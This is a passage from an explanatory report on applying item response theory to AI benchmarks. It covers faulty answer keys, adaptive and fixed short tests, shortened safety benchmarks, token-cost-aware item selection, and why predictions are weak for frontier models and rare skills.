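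Repairing a question can also make it more informative. Under the same 1PL model, the information a question gives about GPT-5.2's ability rises from 0.12 to 0.25. The narrow range of scores on the repaired questions suggests that they separate models poorly, which would make the gain smaller.

Models' stated confidence may add evidence about faulty questions that is missing from their 0/1 scores. Zhai and colleagues found that average confidence rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points when they repaired faulty question statements, so low confidence may be a sign of ambiguity. A wrong answer key should instead show up as models confidently agreeing on a different answer.

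### Testing statistical flags against the audits

No published study appears to have tested whether IRT flags the HLE questions that auditors found faulty. Land and Bikel's seven benchmarks did not include HLE. In Stanford AIMS Lab's public response matrix, only 39% of the HLE entries are filled, or about seven answers per question.

A simple first test would be to check how often the HLE-Verified auditors changed the answers to the 85 questions that all 29 models failed. If the rate was much higher than usual, wrong keys would explain many of the failures. The next step would be to rescore the models' original choices against the corrected keys. If the strongest models had mostly chosen the new answer to a question, that question was probably never very hard.

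Agreement between flags and audit labels could still be misleading. Zhai and colleagues sometimes sent a question back to experts because strong models kept failing it, and Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. A statistic based on model failures would match such labels partly because the labels also depend on model failures. Yeadon and colleagues chose questions without regard to model failures, but they reviewed only short-answer questions, so their sample includes none of the multiple-choice questions in the IRT study. A fair test would need experts to check a random sample of questions without knowing how any model had answered.

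## Shorter tests and prediction of performance on new tasks

Running a large mixed benchmark in full is expensive. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports that testing one model on HELM takes more than 4,000 hours of processor time, or over $10,000 in fees. After estimating the item parameters from a panel's answers, evaluators can give a new model a small part of the benchmark and predict its performance on the rest. They can use the same items for every model or choose each item based on the model's previous answers.

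### Fixed short tests

Maia Polo and colleagues shortened several benchmarks to 100 items per dataset, including MMLU, which has 14,000. They fitted a multidimensional 2PL model to earlier models' answers and grouped items with similar discriminations and difficulties. They kept the item nearest the centre of each group and weighted it by the group's size, so the short test covers the main kinds of item in the full one.

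The fit can also predict how a model would do on items it never answered. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items, and a new model gets 62 of the 100 chosen ones right. If its estimated ability implies an average success rate of 70% on the other 900, the estimate for the whole dataset is (62 + 630)/1,000, or 69.2%. The final method averages this estimate with the weighted score on the 100 items, and gives the fit-based estimate more weight when the fit's predictions were accurate for earlier models.

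With data from 395 leaderboard models, the average error on MMLU was about 2 percentage points. For a model that answers 60% of items correctly, a simple random sample of 100 items would give an average error of nearly 4 points.

Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, objected that 395 models are too few to estimate as many as 15 abilities. They used more than 5,000 models and estimated one ability per benchmark. They kept 858 of the 28,632 items in six benchmarks. They first cut each benchmark to 350 items by testing many random subsets, then divided the ability range into bands and picked the most informative item in each band. The second step ensures that the test has items for both weak and strong models.

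The 858 items reproduced the six benchmark scores with a root mean square error of 1.24 points on average, and the overall score with an error of 0.58 points. Part of this accuracy comes from using all six short tests to predict each score. The best of 10,000 random selections of the same size had an error of 0.80 points on the overall score, so careful selection reduced the error by only 0.22 points. Many of the test models were probably closely related to models in the data used for the fit, which would make both methods look more accurate than they would be on an unrelated model.

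A fixed short test is easier to memorise than a long one. When Kipnis and colleagues trained three small Llama models on one version of metabench, the models' scores rose by 5.8 to 8.1 points on that version but by only 0.4 to 3.3 points on a second version with different items. A second version is therefore a useful check for memorisation, as long as developers haven't trained on both.

### One step of an adaptive test

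Adaptive testing starts with an estimate of the model's ability. It then repeatedly gives the model the unused item with the most information at the current estimate and uses the answer to update that estimate. It stops when the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

Suppose the prior for the new model's ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the pool has three items that follow the 2PL.

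| Item | a | b | Information at θ = 0 | At θ = 0.55 | At θ = −0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.55 | used | used |
| B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Item A comes first because it has the most information at θ = 0. If the model gets it right, the most probable ability rises to 0.55, and the hard item B becomes the best choice. If the model gets it wrong, the estimate falls to −0.42 and C comes next. Item B has the highest discrimination in the pool, but it would add little information about a model that will almost certainly fail it.

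The prior counts as one unit of information. After a correct answer to A, the total information is 1.52 and the standard error is 1/√1.52, or 0.81. Stopping at a standard error of 0.3 requires a total of 11.1, which takes around 20 items at about 0.5 each. This rule assumes local independence, so the test will stop too early if the software picks several near-copies of one good item.

### Fluid Benchmarking

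In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to models during training, when developers need frequent measurements that take little compute. They fitted a separate 2PL to each of six benchmarks (ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande), using the answers of 102 models. Fitting a single ability across all six benchmarks worked less well, as did fitting several abilities within a benchmark. They then tested six other language models, each at 61 to 94 points during its training.

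They measured validity by checking whether a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another meant to test the same capability, pairing ARC Challenge with MMLU and HellaSwag with WinoGrande. To measure variance, they added up the sizes of all the rises and falls in a training curve and divided by the net change, so a smooth rise scores about 1. Lower figures are better for both measures.

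| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | 100 items | 500 items | Variation, 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

With 100 or 500 items, scoring the answers with IRT gives most of the improvement in rank distance, and adaptive selection gives most of the reduction in variance. Ten adaptively selected items gave a curve about as steady as 500 random ones.

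The procedure also avoided mislabelled questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01, based on an earlier review of the benchmark. The fit allowed only positive discrimination values, so questions with wrong answer keys appeared uninformative and the software rarely selected them.

The validity result is narrower than the term "validity" suggests. ARC Challenge and MMLU are both multiple-choice tests, so a model's skill with that format could help predict its rank on both. The comparison also includes models from early training onwards, so their abilities vary much more than those of two finished models a buyer might choose between.

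Hofmann and colleagues also tried stopping the test when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. For one model on HellaSwag, this took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

### Ten items from a safety benchmark

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested short versions of their eight safety benchmarks on models left out of the fit. About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to rank models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard almost as the full benchmarks do, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 and 97% to 99% fewer items.

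Most of this saving comes from how little data a rough ranking needs, since ten random items would save just as much. Ten adaptively selected items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. If the error from random selection is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, about 15 to 23 random items would be as accurate as the ten adaptive ones. With 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

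The researchers also made a fixed 25-item test for each of the three factors they had found. The refusal test estimated its factor with an error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items. For contextual harm, the errors were nearly the same, at 0.065 and 0.067.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found a similar pattern on six safety benchmarks. On AIR-Bench, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full score, compared with 0.73 for six random items. With 38 items, the correlations were 0.94 for adaptive selection and 0.93 for random selection.

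On SafetyBench, adaptive selection eventually did worse than random selection. Random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection reached only 0.82 with 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 models for this benchmark and held out ten, so they estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from 19 answers. Adaptive selection probably kept choosing items whose discrimination looked high by chance.

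If nobody has published item-level answers, every model in the panel used to fit the item response model has to take the full benchmark first. Each later model then saves a little less than one full run, so with a panel of 80 models, short tests reduce the total amount of testing only after about 80 more models. Short tests make most sense when item-level answers are already public, or when a developer will test hundreds of versions of a model.

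### Predicting tasks that a model has not taken

Most of these studies measure how well a short test reproduces the results of the benchmark it came from. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) judged methods by how efficiently they predict a model's performance on other tasks. Its dataset, WILD (the Wide-scale Item Level Dataset), contains the answers of 65 models from 26 organisations to 109,564 items. The items come from 163 tasks in 27 datasets, including BIG-bench Hard and its harder replacement, and every model took every task.

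In each of 20 trials, the researchers fitted the item parameters to 55 models and tested the predictions on the other ten. For the main result, each test model answered items from 16 tasks, and the fitted formula predicted its scores on 112 other tasks. The IRT formula had three abilities, one of which affected every item. Because the goal was prediction, the software chose the item whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty in the predicted scores, rather than the item with the most information about one ability.

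After 16 adaptive items, the average prediction error on the 112 tasks was below 7 percentage points. After 128 items, it was below 6. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the researchers measured each model's actual performance on only 128 items per task. If a model's true success rate on a task is 60%, even a prediction of exactly 60% would miss the measured score by about 3.5 points on average.

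The tasks were new to the test models, but the IRT model had been fitted to the other 55 models' answers to every item in them. The result therefore shows that a few of a model's answers can be used to predict its performance on tasks that other models have already tried. It doesn't extend to tasks that no model has tried, since IRT would have no parameters for their items.

The number of items is a poor measure of cost in a mixed benchmark. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and companies charge by the token. For GPT-4o, an average item from Buggy Tables, a BIG-Bench Extra Hard task about faulty data tables, costs 60 times as much as an MMLU question on world religions. Suppose a long item uses 6,000 tokens and has an information of 0.5, while a short one uses 100 tokens and has an information of 0.1. The long item is better if the budget allows a fixed number of items,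 but 60 short items cost the same as one long item and together provide an information of 6.0, if they are independent.

Krumdick and colleagues therefore divided each item's selection score by the number of tokens it was expected to use, counting each input token as half a token. This reduced the number of tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Random selection needed almost 400,000. Choosing the items that used the fewest tokens, regardless of information, worked much worse than considering both token use and information.

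The cost adjustment changes what the test contains. Without it, the software often chose items from Intermediate Algebra and from DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic. With it, both dropped out of the ten most frequently chosen tasks, and short general-knowledge questions became much more common. In a contributor-built benchmark, this rule would tend to leave out long, multi-step tasks, so a model's performance on them would have to be inferred from quick questions.

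Prediction accuracy also varied across tasks and models. BIG-bench Hard, MATH and the reading test SQuAD were among the hardest tasks to predict from 16 items. The hardest model to predict was Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics. A simple regression, fitted separately to each target task, predicted better than IRT when a fixed test had 1,024 items, so IRT's advantage is on short tests.

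### A faithful copy of a flawed score

Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 answer keys are wrong. A model that solves 90% of the sound questions and matches none of the wrong keys scores 81%. A short test calibrated against this faulty total will also give 81% if it reproduces the original score perfectly, even if every question in the short test is sound.

An ability estimate need not have this fault. If an adaptive test avoids most items with wrong answer keys, it may rank models better than the full benchmark does, and its ranking will then agree less well with the benchmark's. High agreement with the full score therefore shows that a short test is a good substitute for the benchmark, but not that the benchmark is a good measure. Choosing items to maximise agreement may even favour keeping the faulty ones.

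Predicting other tasks is a more demanding standard, but the other tasks are usually benchmarks too. If most of them reward the same format or share a scoring error, a test can predict them well just because it shares that format or error. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predict a model's scores on whole benchmarks from its scores on others. They found that five benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, predict the rest of a model's public results to within 3.93 points. The exam evidently separates generally stronger models from weaker ones despite its many wrong answer keys. This makes it a useful predictor, even if its physics score isn't an accurate measure of physics ability.

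Evaluators use safety tests to learn how models will behave in use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that a reduced test doesn't show that the full benchmark predicts safety after release. To test that, evaluators would have to compare scores with records of real failures, which none of these studies had.

### New models with different strengths

A short test works for a new model if the model's pattern of right and wrong answers resembles the panel's. Some evidence suggests that the resemblance can last. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted their method to older models and found errors of about 2 points on the most recent ones. The method also worked on 40 models specialised in fields such as biology, finance and programming. But the recent models came from the same leaderboard as the older ones, and most were probably similar in design.

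*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) made a broader comparison, of 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, and its results were less encouraging. Using regression to predict the missing answers from a random sample of items did better than most of the more elaborate methods. When the new models were stronger than those in the panel, all the methods became much less accurate, and few beat the plain average of a random sample. The paper concludes that prediction fails "at the evaluation frontier", where evaluators need it most.

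Adaptive tests have trouble with models much stronger than the panel, partly because the difficulty scale ends at what the panel can solve. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no panel model has solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model will reach those items quickly, and the software then has no basis for choosing among them. Regular refits with newer models help, but the first model of a new kind always arrives before a refit can include it.

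Including some random items guards against errors in the fit, because the results on them can be used to correct its prediction. Suppose the fit predicts 70% on the whole benchmark and 68% on a random sample, but the model actually scores 76% on that sample. Adding the 8-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 78%. Zhang and colleagues adapted a technique that makes this kind of correction, and it consistently beat the plain average, even for stronger models, though the gains were modest.

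Evaluators can also check whether a model's answers are consistent with the fitted curves. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a set of answers is at the estimated ability, so a model that fails easy items and solves hard ones fits poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one to look for models that had been told to be extra cautious on only some HarmBench items. It flagged at least 80% of these cases at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. This check suits a fixed test with a wide range of difficulty better than an adaptive test. An adaptive test mostly asks questions that the model has about an even chance of answering correctly, so neither a right nor a wrong answer is surprising.

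### Rare skills

Suppose a benchmark has 5,000 items, and 50 of them test translation from a little-known language. A random test of 100 items has a 36% chance of containing none of the 50. Selecting items by information may be even more likely to leave them out, because success on them only weakly predicts success on the other items. Comparing short-test scores with full-benchmark scores won't reveal the omission, because a model that went from failing all 50 to solving all 50 would gain only one percentage point on the full benchmark, less than the typical error of a short test.

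Model rankings from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' truthfulness test had a correlation of 0.73 with rankings on TruthfulQA. When they used the same number of items in a single test covering all eight safety benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.60.

Evaluators can set a minimum number of items for each task, but this quickly lengthens the test. Ten items from each of BIG-bench's 204 tasks would make a test of 2,040 items, and the standard error of each task's score could still be as high as 16 points. A short test is therefore better for tracking a model's general level between full runs than for finding out whether it has a particular unusual skill.
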